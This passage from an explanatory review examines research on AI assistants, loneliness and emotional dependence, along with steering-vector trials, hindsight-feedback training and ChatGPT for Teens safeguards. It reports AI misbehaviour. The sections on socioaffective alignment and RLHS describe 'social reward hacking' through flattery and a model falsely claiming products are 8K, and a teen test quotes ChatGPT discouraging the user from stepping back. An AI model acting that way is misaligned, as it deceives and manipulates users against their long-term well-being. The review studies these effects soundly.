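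People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from stopping, but how many minutes a day they used it made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so removing it changes more of what they do. The result for minutes may be less reliable, because people had to estimate their daily use, which is harder to remember than roughly when they opened an account.

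This was a randomised experiment, so it provides much stronger evidence than the year-long surveys that AI use affects loneliness. It still has several weaknesses:

- More people dropped out of the one-day group. Only 74% of that group completed the final survey of the experiment, compared with 86% of the two-week group, perhaps because the bonus for abstaining was about $6 for one day and $80 for two weeks. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, that could have produced part of the difference.
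- Only 442 of the 625 people answered the follow-up survey, so the figure of 0.16 is less certain than it looks.
- The researchers chose the sample size to detect effects of 0.3 or more. Repeated surveys made the estimates more precise, but the true effect on loneliness could still be smaller than 0.10.
- Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. People who depend on it more would probably have refused, and they might have found two weeks without it much harder.

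Of the people in the two-week group who stayed to the end, 19% broke the rules by using AI, which probably made the effect of stopping look smaller than it was. When the researchers adjusted the main analysis for dropout, they got similar results.

It is unclear why loneliness stayed lower after the experiment. The two-week group said they were still using AI less, but the records of those who shared their ChatGPT data showed no significant difference in use between the groups. Perhaps some people had got back into the habit of asking friends for help and continued to do so while also using ChatGPT.

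### How saving time can cost company

Zhao and colleagues explain their results by displacement, in which using a technology replaces contact with people. Most simply, an hour spent with a chatbot can't be spent with a friend. An assistant can also remove a reason for contact. Someone who gets a recipe from ChatGPT doesn't need to phone their mother for it, and they would probably have talked about more than the recipe.

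A terse assistant that answers in two seconds removes a reason to phone someone just as well as one that is warm, flattering or hard to leave. Speeding up people's work may therefore leave them with less human contact, and a company that measures only the time saved won't notice. Developers can't avoid this problem simply by making assistants less friendly.

Faster work could instead give people more time for their friends, but the participants saw more people when they went without AI, so for them any such benefit seems to have been smaller than the loss. They also worked about as long without it, so if ChatGPT had been saving them much time, they had probably been filling it with more work, as the employees at the technology company did.

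People's own accounts of the two weeks offer some support for displacement. About 42% of those who gave up AI described better social interactions, another 42% noticed little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed ones. But only 8% mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. A similar number said they had more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices, and others said they felt more present in conversations.

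So lost requests for help are probably only part of the explanation, unless people didn't notice how often they used to ask. An exploratory analysis found that people who were socialising more after a week, or were more satisfied with their social lives, tended to be less lonely at the end. But the researchers randomly assigned only the break from AI, so the experiment gives causal evidence that the break reduced loneliness and much weaker evidence about how it did so.

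The study also didn't survey the people participants turned to in place of ChatGPT. A mother may be delighted by a call about a recipe, but a colleague explaining the same spreadsheet for the third time may wish ChatGPT were back. Some people use an assistant to avoid burdening others.

Even so, displacement can affect people who never use AI. Zhang and colleagues point out in their study of Character.AI users that when someone takes their questions and troubles to a chatbot, the friend they would have called loses some company too. An experiment on scattered individuals could therefore underestimate the total effect. The participants gave up AI for two weeks, but their friends and colleagues could keep using it and had no new reason to call them.

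Displacement could also reinforce itself, because a person who stops asking others for help may gradually have fewer people to ask and so find the assistant more useful. The larger benefit for long-term users would fit this pattern, though two weeks is too short to observe it.

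## Who becomes emotionally dependent, and does the tuning cause it?

People are emotionally dependent on an assistant if losing it causes them distress. Someone can use an assistant instead of calling a friend and still not mind much when it goes offline. A large experiment found that tuning a model to seek a relationship makes people somewhat more attached to it, and that attachment peaks at about the level of friendliness people like best. Strong signs of attachment seem to be rare among ChatGPT users. Dependence is more common among heavy users, but some of them may use the assistant heavily because of problems they already had.

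### Turning a model's friendliness up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to make it either seek or avoid a relationship with the user.

A language model represents a message as long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers before it picks the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at a chosen layer:

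new activations = original activations + *λ* × steering vector

The multiplier *λ* (lambda) sets the dose. If two of the original numbers are 2.0 and −1.0, and the matching numbers in the vector are 0.4 and 0.2, a dose of 0.5 changes the original numbers to 2.2 and −0.9. A dose of −1 changes them to 1.6 and −1.2.

To find a vector that controls friendliness, the researchers had language models write about 16,000 pairs of replies. In one reply of each pair, the assistant sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings, confiding in the user or showing an interest in the user's life, and in the other it was formal and distant. The researchers then trained the vector until adding it made friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made distant ones more likely.

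A system prompt can also make a model friendlier, but users can often undo this by asking the model to behave differently. In simulated conversations, requests such as "act more like a tool" hardly changed the steered model's behavior, so participants in a long trial were likely to keep getting the level of friendliness they were assigned.

In the main trial, researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) and either emotional topics or government policy to discuss. They gave half of the people a model that remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started talking to the model stayed to the end. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey a month later.

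These are the differences between people who had a relationship-seeking model (a positive dose) and those who had a relationship-avoiding one (a negative dose), on scales from 0 to 100:

| What people reported | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| The model is engaging | +7.4 | Yes |
| The model is likeable | +5.4 | Yes |
| The model is helpful | +0.2 | No |
| Feeling understood by and connected to it | +10.3 | Yes |
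| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Yes |
| Relying on it for problems and advice | +2.7 | Yes |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | Yes |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Yes |

The trial assigned doses at random, so it provides good evidence that a model's manner can cause attachment. It is less clear which part of that manner was responsible. Kirk and colleagues found on a separate test that stronger doses also made the model more sycophantic, so some of the attachment may have come from flattery.

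### Liking fades while attachment grows

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern over the month.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, partly because people tired of the relationship-seeking models and partly because they warmed to the others. A company that compared the models in a single conversation would have overestimated their long-run advantage in engagement almost threefold.

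People grew sadder each week about the conversations ending, and slightly more so with friendlier models. The reported trends imply a gap between friendlier and less friendly models of roughly five points in the first week and seven in the last, so most of the difference was there early on. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the model for good. That is some evidence of attachment, but people may also feel sad when an evening class ends without being dependent on it.

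At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model or leave. About 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice those in the single-session trial. People said goodbye most often to moderately friendly models, but also fairly often to the coldest one, so goodbye rates for friendly and distant models did not differ significantly overall.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking and their sadness at parting rose or fell over the month. They found "signals of dependency formation" in the 23% whose liking fell while their sadness rose. The sorting used only the direction of each trend, so even tiny changes counted. Sadness rose for about 68% of people and liking fell for about 41%, so if the two trends were unrelated, 28% of people would show both. The pattern was less common than that because liking and sadness tended to rise or fall together.

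Comparing doses is more informative. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. When the researchers compared friendly models discussing emotional topics with distant models discussing policy, the difference was one more person in every 11.

In this trial, the tuning increased attachment, but a month with the friendlier model made no detectable difference to people's emotional health or social health (a combined measure of loneliness and social connection). People felt slightly better just after talking to a friendly model, but this boost faded over the month. The participants were from the general public, and a month may be too short for someone's life to change much.

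### The most likeable dose is also the stickiest

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of friendliness (0.5). The strongest dose put people off, perhaps because they find it unsettling when a machine claims to have deep feelings.

A company that tunes its models only for the manner users rate highest may also choose the one that makes them most attached. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model behaved like Llama at a dose of about 0.28, which is more than halfway from neutral to the peak.

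What people talked about mattered at least as much as how friendly the model was. Discussing emotional topics instead of policy raised people's reliance on the model by 8.6 points, about three times as much as a friendlier manner did, and raised their intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points. A developer could therefore make an assistant more distant and still see users grow more attached because they talk to it about their problems.

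Memory had surprisingly little effect. Even among people whose model had no memory, the friendly versions seemed more personalised than the distant ones, so an assistant may not need to know much about someone to seem as if it does.

### Why a livelier voice didn't seem to increase dependence

The four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues seems to be evidence for the opposite. The researchers compared text chat, a professional voice and an expressive voice, and also varied what people talked about. Some people got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, some got an impersonal one, such as discussing how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest chose their own topics. These combinations made nine groups of about 109 people each.

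Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those who used either voice were less emotionally dependent after four weeks than those who used text chat. The difference was larger for the expressive voice (a regression coefficient of −0.11) than for the professional one (−0.07).

Comparing people who spent equal time with an assistant doesn't rule out that expressive assistants cause dependence, because they could do so by keeping people talking for longer. People did spend the most time with the expressive voice. The advantages of voice also faded among people who used it more.

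A language model classified 47% of the chatbot's text messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the expressive voice and 29% for the professional one. Because all three versions showed some warmth, the trial was not a clean test of warmth against distance. Kirk and colleagues' steering experiment is the better guide to that comparison.

The two trials also had conflicting results on personal conversations. In the ChatGPT trial, people assigned personal topics were less dependent at the end than people who chose their own topics. In the steering trial, emotional topics increased reliance. The measures may explain part of this difference, since the dependence questionnaire covers distress and need, while the reliance questions cover whether people acted on the model's advice or wished they could consult it between sessions. A person can follow good advice without feeling distressed when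 the model is unavailable.

Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited for the ChatGPT trial completed it (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). People who grew bored with the chatbot or uneasy about it may have been more likely to drop out.

### Do people become dependent because they use it heavily?

The clearest pattern in the ChatGPT trial was that the heaviest users were also more dependent on the chatbot at the end, reported more problematic use, and socialised less. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were surprised that the worst outcomes were associated with heavy use and not with voice mode.

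The researchers assigned only the voice, the topic and a minimum of five minutes a day. Participants chose how much longer to talk, and those with a growing need for the chatbot would naturally talk more. Heavy use could cause dependence or result from it, or something else, such as a lonely month, could cause both.

The findings of Phang and colleagues are hard to interpret. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, and people who used it more saw their socialising decline. Yet the people who were least sociable at the start socialised more by the end, on average. This may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low scores to rise when measured again. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.22, so time accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that change.

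People who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice, which can make it look as if voice causes the emotion. The researchers used software to look for emotional cues in nearly 400,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and most of the cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text ones. But when they randomly assigned people to voice or text in the trial, they found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional.

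Phang and colleagues also studied ChatGPT's heaviest voice users, those who ranked among the top 1,000 by voice messages on at least one day. Among about 6,000 of them, most showed a given emotional cue, such as seeking support, in few or none of their conversations. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Over time, emotional use rose in a small group, fell in another and stayed about the same for most. The researchers couldn't tell from the company's records whether the model or events in people's lives caused the changes.

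A survey of 4,076 ChatGPT users found that heavy voice users were only slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups did not. Users chose whether to respond to a pop-up invitation, so the survey may have missed people who had little interest in the subject or were embarrassed by it.

### How many people are affected?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". OpenAI looks for attachment that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. Platformer calculated that this was about 1.2 million people in October 2025, when ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion, so the same share would be 1.8 million.

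That figure could be far too high or too low, because it comes from an automatic system used to detect something rare. OpenAI acknowledges that the system has to allow some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Suppose 600,000 of the 1.2 billion users are really attached in this way. If the system flags 80% of them and 0.11% of everyone else, it flags 480,000 people correctly and about 1.3 million by mistake. The total is again 1.8 million, but nearly three-quarters are false alarms.

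If the system instead made no false alarms but missed half of the real cases, the true number would be 3.6 million. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the error rates needed to choose between these possibilities, and the company warns that its estimates may change materially.

The weekly estimate includes people who had one bad week, and different people may show signs of dependence in different weeks, so the number affected over a year could be larger. The estimate is also more than a year old, and ChatGPT's models and users have changed since. It doesn't cover companion chatbots, whose users are often looking for a relationship.

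Many more people use AI for emotional support than show signs of heightened attachment. Before the steering trial, 33% of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants. Only 4% did so every day.

### Who is at higher risk?

The evidence on age is mixed. In the British sample, younger people were more likely to have turned to AI for company or support. In the ChatGPT trial, older participants were slightly more likely to be emotionally dependent after four weeks. Both can be true if younger people seek out AI companionship more often but older people react more strongly when a study gives them a chatbot. However, the finding about older people came from an exploratory analysis of many characteristics, which can easily produce a pattern by chance.

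Parents of teenagers can learn little from these trials. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) states that both of the company's studies excluded people who said they were under 18, and the British trials admitted only adults.

Fang and colleagues found higher dependence among people who had used companion chatbots before the trial, and among people who trusted ChatGPT more or saw it as a friend. The researchers measured trust and friendship at the end of the trial, so these may be effects of dependence as much as causes. People who were dependent on the chatbot after the first week tended to be dependent after the fourth, which suggests that companies could identify some of them early.

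Fang and colleagues found that people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier at the end of the trial. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) covers other studies that linked dependence on AI, or heavier engagement with it, to insecure attachment (discomfort with closeness or fear of rejection), social anxiety, depression and low self-esteem. Most of those studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show which came first.

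Users often describe turning to AI when they were distressed. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, felt sad about "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes earlier research in which distressed and isolated people formed bonds with Replika when it gave them emotional support and a sense of security.

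People can also become dependent on an assistant without looking for company. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi and Fang (2026) argue that people often get emotional support from an assistant by accident while using it for a task, much as colleagues become friends by working together. If the experience is good, they are more likely to turn to AI next time. In research done with OpenAI, talking to an AI about personal issues for five minutes a day over 28 days reduced people's preference for human support by 10.3% and raised their preference for AI support by 11.6%.

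Emotional dependence could begin with encouragement. A student who asks for help with an essay and gets a kind word about a bad week might bring the next bad week to the assistant too. A preference for AI support could become dependence if the student stops telling friends about bad weeks.

### Is it addiction?

Some users describe their habit as an addiction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 online posts and comments. Users described chatbots crowding out other activities and failed attempts to quit, which resemble the symptoms of behavioural addictions such as gambling. The researchers found three patterns:

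- escaping into role play
- treating the chatbot as a companion
- going down "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people keep pursuing one question after another

The last pattern doesn't require a warm chatbot. Shen and colleagues think the common appeal is that a chatbot, like a genie, grants almost any request instantly and with little effort. If so, making an assistant less friendly would help only some people.

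These accounts come from people who already thought they had a problem, so they show what compulsive use is like but not how common it is. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes chatbots as a possible setting for behavioural addiction but notes that research on psychiatric harm is still limited.

Sceptics think the word "addiction" is premature. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) question the idea of ChatGPT addiction in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*. One reason for caution is how researchers measure dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* discusses a questionnaire item about feeling "uneasy, anxious, or upset" without AI chatbots. An office worker with a report due in an hour might agree with it without being emotionally attached to the chatbot. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales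 may confuse emotional and practical dependence in this way.

Yan reviewed 51 peer-reviewed publications and found that researchers use "attachment", "reliance", "problematic use" and "dependence" for overlapping but different things. Yan would reserve "dependence" for cases in which people have lost some control over their use of conversational AI or that use has harmed their lives. Of the 51 publications, 22 directly studied people's use of conversational AI or its effects. Yan judged the evidence about cause and effect to be moderate in six of these and weaker in the other 16, and none supported a firm causal conclusion.

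The steering trial showed that friendly models increase sadness at parting, reliance and the wish for more AI companionship. By that standard, it did not show that they cause dependence. These effects might come before dependence or might never lead to it. But the trial does weaken the broader sceptical claim that chatbots are linked to attachment only because needy people choose them. Yan's review excluded preprints, the form in which the steering trial first appeared, and one person selected and judged all the studies.

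Whether people can be truly attached to a chatbot is a separate dispute. In psychology, an attachment is a bond with someone a person turns to for comfort and misses when apart. Harvard D3 describes an argument that AI companions are "hyper attachment objects" because they respond personally, are always available and rarely reject anyone. Replika users in one study felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

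A one-sided bond can hurt when it ends, even if a chatbot gives up nothing for the user, as a sceptic might argue by extending Arnett's point about praise. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* suggests looking instead at whether people can adapt when a particular AI changes or disappears, and whether their distress lasts or disrupts daily life. It presents this as an idea to test, not an established syndrome.

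### Could dependence be a way of coping?

Someone who relies on a chatbot during a crisis may be using the best support they can find. Yan notes that attachment to AI can make up for something missing in a person's life without being a disorder. On this view, dependence is partly a sign of distress, and a warm assistant may be helping the people who score worst on the questionnaires.

Some evidence fits this. *The User-In-Context Framework* cites a survey in which attachment to AI companions was associated with greater well-being but a less clear sense of self. In the ChatGPT trial, people who were already dependent after the first week ended up less dependent with the expressive voice than with text chat, and less dependent with personal conversations than with topics of their own choice. High scores tend to fall on a second measurement anyway, but that would happen in every group, so it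 doesn't explain the differences between groups. A colder assistant might have been worse for these people.

The steering trial offers less support for the idea that talking to AI helps people cope. After a month, people who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved, while the emotional group had stayed about the same. So emotional conversations may have made people miss a benefit they could have got elsewhere, without making them worse. However, most participants were not in crisis and talked because the study paid them to, so the trial is a poor test of how well an assistant comforts someone who needs it.

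Coping can also turn into dependence. A recently widowed man might talk to an assistant every night because the house is quiet. In March, he would probably score high on any scale of emotional dependence. By autumn, he may be sleeping better and seeing his neighbours again, and may forget to open the app for a week. Or he may have stopped answering his neighbours' calls because the assistant is easier to talk to. His score and his time in the app in March could be the same in both cases.

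## Can an assistant encourage people without being built to hold them?

Time in the app can't show whether an assistant is helping someone like the widower, so a company that wants to encourage people without holding on to them has to measure something else and train or design the assistant around it. The best-supported method is to ask people to judge advice after they know how it turned out, but the evidence for it comes mostly from a short experiment about shopping. Companies have also released safeguards such as break reminders, but users can easily get around some of them, and there is little evidence that they work.

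### Judging an assistant by its effect on a person

AI alignment usually means making a system act on goals that its users or developers already have. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that a person's goals change when they talk to an assistant every day. A man whose assistant flatters him for months may come to want flattery and rate it highly, and the assistant would then count as aligned by the usual definition.

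Socioaffective alignment means fitting an assistant to a person's goals while accounting for how the two influence each other. A developer would judge the assistant partly by how it changes the person's goals, abilities and relationships over time. One kind of failure is what Kirk and colleagues call "social reward hacking", in which the AI uses social cues, such as flattery, to get longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it.

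The proposal describes three dilemmas, one for each need in self-determination theory. For competence, the assistant can give people what they want now or challenge them for their later benefit. For autonomy, people's choices should remain their own even though the assistant keeps shaping those choices. For relatedness, AI company can comfort people but may displace human company. The proposal doesn't include a way to score an assistant on any of these, so developers still need usable measures.

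### Asking again once people know the outcome

Users usually rate an answer before they have acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether later feedback trains a more honest model. For a shopping assistant, their method works like this:

1. A simulated customer who needs, say, a television with 8K resolution asks the assistant about three products.
2. The customer buys one or decides against all three.
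3. A language model simulates what happens next, so a buyer might learn that the television isn't 8K.
4. The customer compares two such experiences, and training favours the assistant's behaviour in the better one.

For comparison, the researchers trained other models on feedback given before step 3. In one example, a model trained that way falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while a model trained with hindsight correctly stated that none did. An assistant can get a better immediate rating by raising the customer's hopes, but that doesn't change the product the customer receives. The simulated outcomes can be imperfect, as long as their errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer.

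The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two kinds of assistant:

| Outcome | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference. But the purchases were imaginary, participants learned the outcome during the same session, and it is much easier to check whether a television has 8K resolution than to check advice about whether to apologise to a sister.

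In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected delayed ratings of real conversations. Their browser extension, BITE, prompts people to rate a chatbot's advice on subjects such as travel, shopping or relationships. It then looks for a related event, such as a booking confirmation by email, and prompts them to rate the advice again. Over two weeks, eight people had 182 such conversations and gave second ratings for 71. When their trust in an answer changed, it usually fell, often because they had checked other sources.

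With eight people and six qualities to rate, that result (*p* = 0.045) could easily be due to chance. The trial is more useful for showing the practical difficulties. Most conversations never got a second rating, and the extension has to monitor people's browsing and email to time its request for one. BITE keeps browsing records on users' computers unless they agree to share them, but a large company might not be so careful.

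Waiting also doesn't help if people never find out that the advice was bad. For example, Claude users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. And people who have given up on a goal may not answer a survey about it, which would make an assistant look better than it is.

### One running coach, scored in different ways

A developer can also reward progress towards a goal the user has set. Suppose a company tries three versions of a running coach on similar groups of people, all of whom want to run three times a week. One version chats with them all week, another reminds them before every run, and the third gradually teaches them to plan their own running. After 12 weeks everyone leaves the app, and three months later the company checks who is still running. The results might look like this:

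| Version | Messages from each user a week | Planned runs completed | Still running three months after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats all week | 30 | 60% | 20% |
| Reminds before every run | 10 | 85% | 30% |
| Hands over the planning | 4 | 75% | 55% |

The chatty coach scores highest by far on weekly messages, although its users run least. The coach with the reminders scores highest on runs completed. If the company gives equal weight to runs completed and to running after the app is gone, the chatty coach scores 0.40, the coach with the reminders 0.575, and the coach that hands over the planning 0.65. The last coach stays first unless runs completed during the programme get more than about 71% of the weight.

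The numbers above are invented, but a field test with a robot supports the idea that the choice of reward changes what a system learns. For *What you reward is what you learn* (2026), Song, Okafuji and colleagues put a talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. An algorithm adjusted how fast the robot spoke and how much detail it gave. The researchers tested three separate rewards for the algorithm, based on high user ratings, conversations that ended with thanks or a goodbye, and conversations with at least two turns. The algorithm came to select different ways of speaking under each reward. These were brief encounters with strangers, so they don't show what a reward would do to someone's habits.

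Rewarding progress may also mean accepting some unhappy users. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used records of past conversations to estimate how different coaching rules would have performed. For two of four types of user, a rule of always using a software tool scored higher on an objective measure than a rule of never using one, but it left people less satisfied.

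A coach can also score well on a measure of progress without helping. If the reward is the share of planned runs completed, the easiest way to raise it is to plan fewer runs. Some users of the exercise coach in the Bloom trial complained that it was too quick to make plans easier. Counting total runs prevents that but rewards a coach for getting people to run with a sore knee. The company would have to let runners set and change the goal, treat injuries separately, and count everyone who started, including those who dropped out in week two. It would also need a comparison group with no coach.

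### A limit on flattery and reliance

A developer can also train for helpfulness while capping the behaviour it wants to avoid. Suppose one version of an assistant scores 0.84 for helpfulness and flatters people in 12% of its replies, while another scores 0.80 and flatters in 4%. If the developer subtracts 0.3 times the share of flattering replies from each score, the first version still wins, by 0.804 to 0.788. A 5% cap on flattering replies would rule out the first version regardless of its helpfulness score.

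During training, an algorithm can enforce the cap by adjusting the penalty:

reward = helpfulness − *λ* × flattery

The algorithm raises the penalty on flattery, *λ*, while the model flatters more often than the cap allows, and lowers it when flattery falls below the cap. The developer therefore has to decide how much flattery is acceptable, but doesn't have to guess the right penalty. A second penalty term can limit reliance in the same way.

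Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer an optional mode tuned for long-term well-being, with limits on unjustified agreement, manipulation and encouragement to escalate. They don't test the proposal. *CALMRec* (2026) describes a similar approach for a recommendation system. Its designers choose how much weight to give clicks and other immediate feedback, but only from settings that meet minimum standards for delayed satisfaction and variety.

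A developer can also limit how strongly users' approval shapes a model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving chatbots already in public use, reports that predicted thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often rated the final answer but not an early clarifying question, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. That would be a serious flaw in an encouraging assistant, which may need to ask whether the student still wants to write the essay. The developers kept the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking possible answers.

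A cap on average flattery can also miss a small group. A model that flatters 2% of users in every reply and nobody else would pass a 5% cap. A developer would need caps for separate groups, including people who show signs of distress, and would first have to find those groups.

The cap also depends on a good test for flattery, and common tests penalise tact. Reliance is no easier to measure. A limit on hours of use would restrict a translator who works with an assistant all day, and might miss someone who uses it for only ten minutes a day but asks it to make every decision.

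### Encouragement that fades

Teachers often give beginners a lot of help and withdraw it as they improve, which educators call scaffolding. An assistant could do the same with encouragement. The running coach might send a reminder before every run at first, skip one after the runner has gone out unprompted three times in a row, and start again if she misses two runs. The assistant might ask the stuck student for the main argument of the first essay, and by the third wait for the student to offer it.

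Kirk and colleagues suggest a related method, "friction by design", which makes AI help slightly harder to get so that people don't lose their own abilities. ChatGPT's Study mode is an example, because it responds with hints and questions instead of doing the work. It is part of ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and restrictions that OpenAI launched in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17.

*ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, found this friction easy to remove. In Study mode, requests to complete homework often brought up a menu with the option "Show me the answer". With the mode off, ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 attempts, usually after suggesting that the student turn it on. Before the launch, it had done so in about 80% of attempts. Parents could schedule hours for Study mode, but a teenager could leave it by deleting "@study"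 from a message.

An adult who wants to learn may need only a suggestion. OpenAI presents the menu as a way to give teenagers a choice, but a student with homework due in 15 minutes will probably choose the answer.

Fading is also harder with motivation than with skill. Someone who has learned to add fractions can usually still do it a month later, but someone who ran happily all autumn may stop in January. If the coach goes quiet because the runner has stopped replying, it may be withdrawing help from someone who is giving up. None of the trials of AI coaches discussed earlier compared fading encouragement with constant encouragement. A good test would randomly assign people to one or the other, take both coaches away, and then count people's runs for several months.

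### Sending people to other people

An assistant can respond to a problem by suggesting that the person talk to a friend, teacher or clinician. OpenAI says it designed ChatGPT for Teens to support "real-world relationships", and the Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment has some evidence on how often the product refers people elsewhere.

Psychiatrists chose 201 messages about mental health that they thought called for a crisis resource. Testers sent them from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the August launch:

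| What ChatGPT's reply included | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT became more likely to suggest a parent or another adult and less likely to suggest professional help. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teenage settings may not have caused these changes.

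More referrals would not always be better. The psychiatrists judged that none of 30 messages about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in response to 27 of them. Teenagers who see a referral under almost every answer may stop reading the referrals. ChatGPT also rarely suggested talking to an adult when the possible problem was the teenager's relationship with ChatGPT. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

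Before the launch, nearly all the replies to the 201 messages contained a question, such as whether the teenager felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% did, though ChatGPT still offered to keep helping. A developer who removes follow-up questions because they prolong conversations could therefore also remove safety checks. Counting question marks can't distinguish "Have you taken anything?" from "What else is on your mind?", so someone has to make that distinction.

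The testers were adults playing teenagers, so the assessment can't show whether a real teenager would call the hotline or talk to a parent. To find out, a company would need to ask people later, with their permission, whether they had contacted anyone and whether it had helped. Telling a lonely person to "talk to a friend" may only remind them that they don't have one. Suggesting a local running group with a meeting time might be more useful.

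### Control over tone and memory

Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose among three roles. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. The company would explain in plain language what each role changes. When the coach disagreed with the user, it would briefly explain why, citing the evidence or the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or switch roles.

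This would let the student ask for a coach on Monday. But on Thursday night, with the essay due, the student could switch to the concierge and have it write the essay. One remedy would be to let people choose in advance to delay any switch until the next morning. In the two-selves model, that would give the decision back to the reflective self.

If the steering trial is a guide, people who set an assistant's tone to the one they like best may also be choosing the one that makes it hardest to stop using. A company could warn them about this, but nobody has tested whether a warning would change their choice.

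Parents can switch off ChatGPT's memory for a teenager, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026). That protects privacy but may not make an assistant easier to leave, because memory made little difference to attachment in the steering trial. Letting users erase memories can also conflict with safety. One tester described going without sleep for three days and hearing voices, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT deleted the disclosures from its memory, although it also recommended speaking to an adult.

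Torney and Radesky warn in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls often fail because families don't understand or adopt them. Some are also easy to bypass. Parents can set Quiet Hours, which make ChatGPT unavailable, but the institute's testers got around them by changing the device's time zone.

### Break reminders

ChatGPT has shown break reminders during long sessions since August 2025. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows the original pop-up, which has a note that the user has been chatting for a while and the question "is this a good time for a break?" Its two buttons are labeled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Teenagers are meant to get a reminder after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

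In October 2026, OpenAI published its first figures on teenagers' use. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, reports that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures were working.

Without a comparison group, the figure doesn't show that the reminders had any effect. People who have been chatting for an hour and a half are likely to stop soon anyway. If they had a 12% chance of stopping in any given minute, 47% would stop within five minutes without a reminder. OpenAI could measure the effect by randomly withholding the reminder from some long conversations and comparing how soon people stopped, how much they used ChatGPT that day, and how soon they came back, since a six-minute break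 doesn't achieve much.

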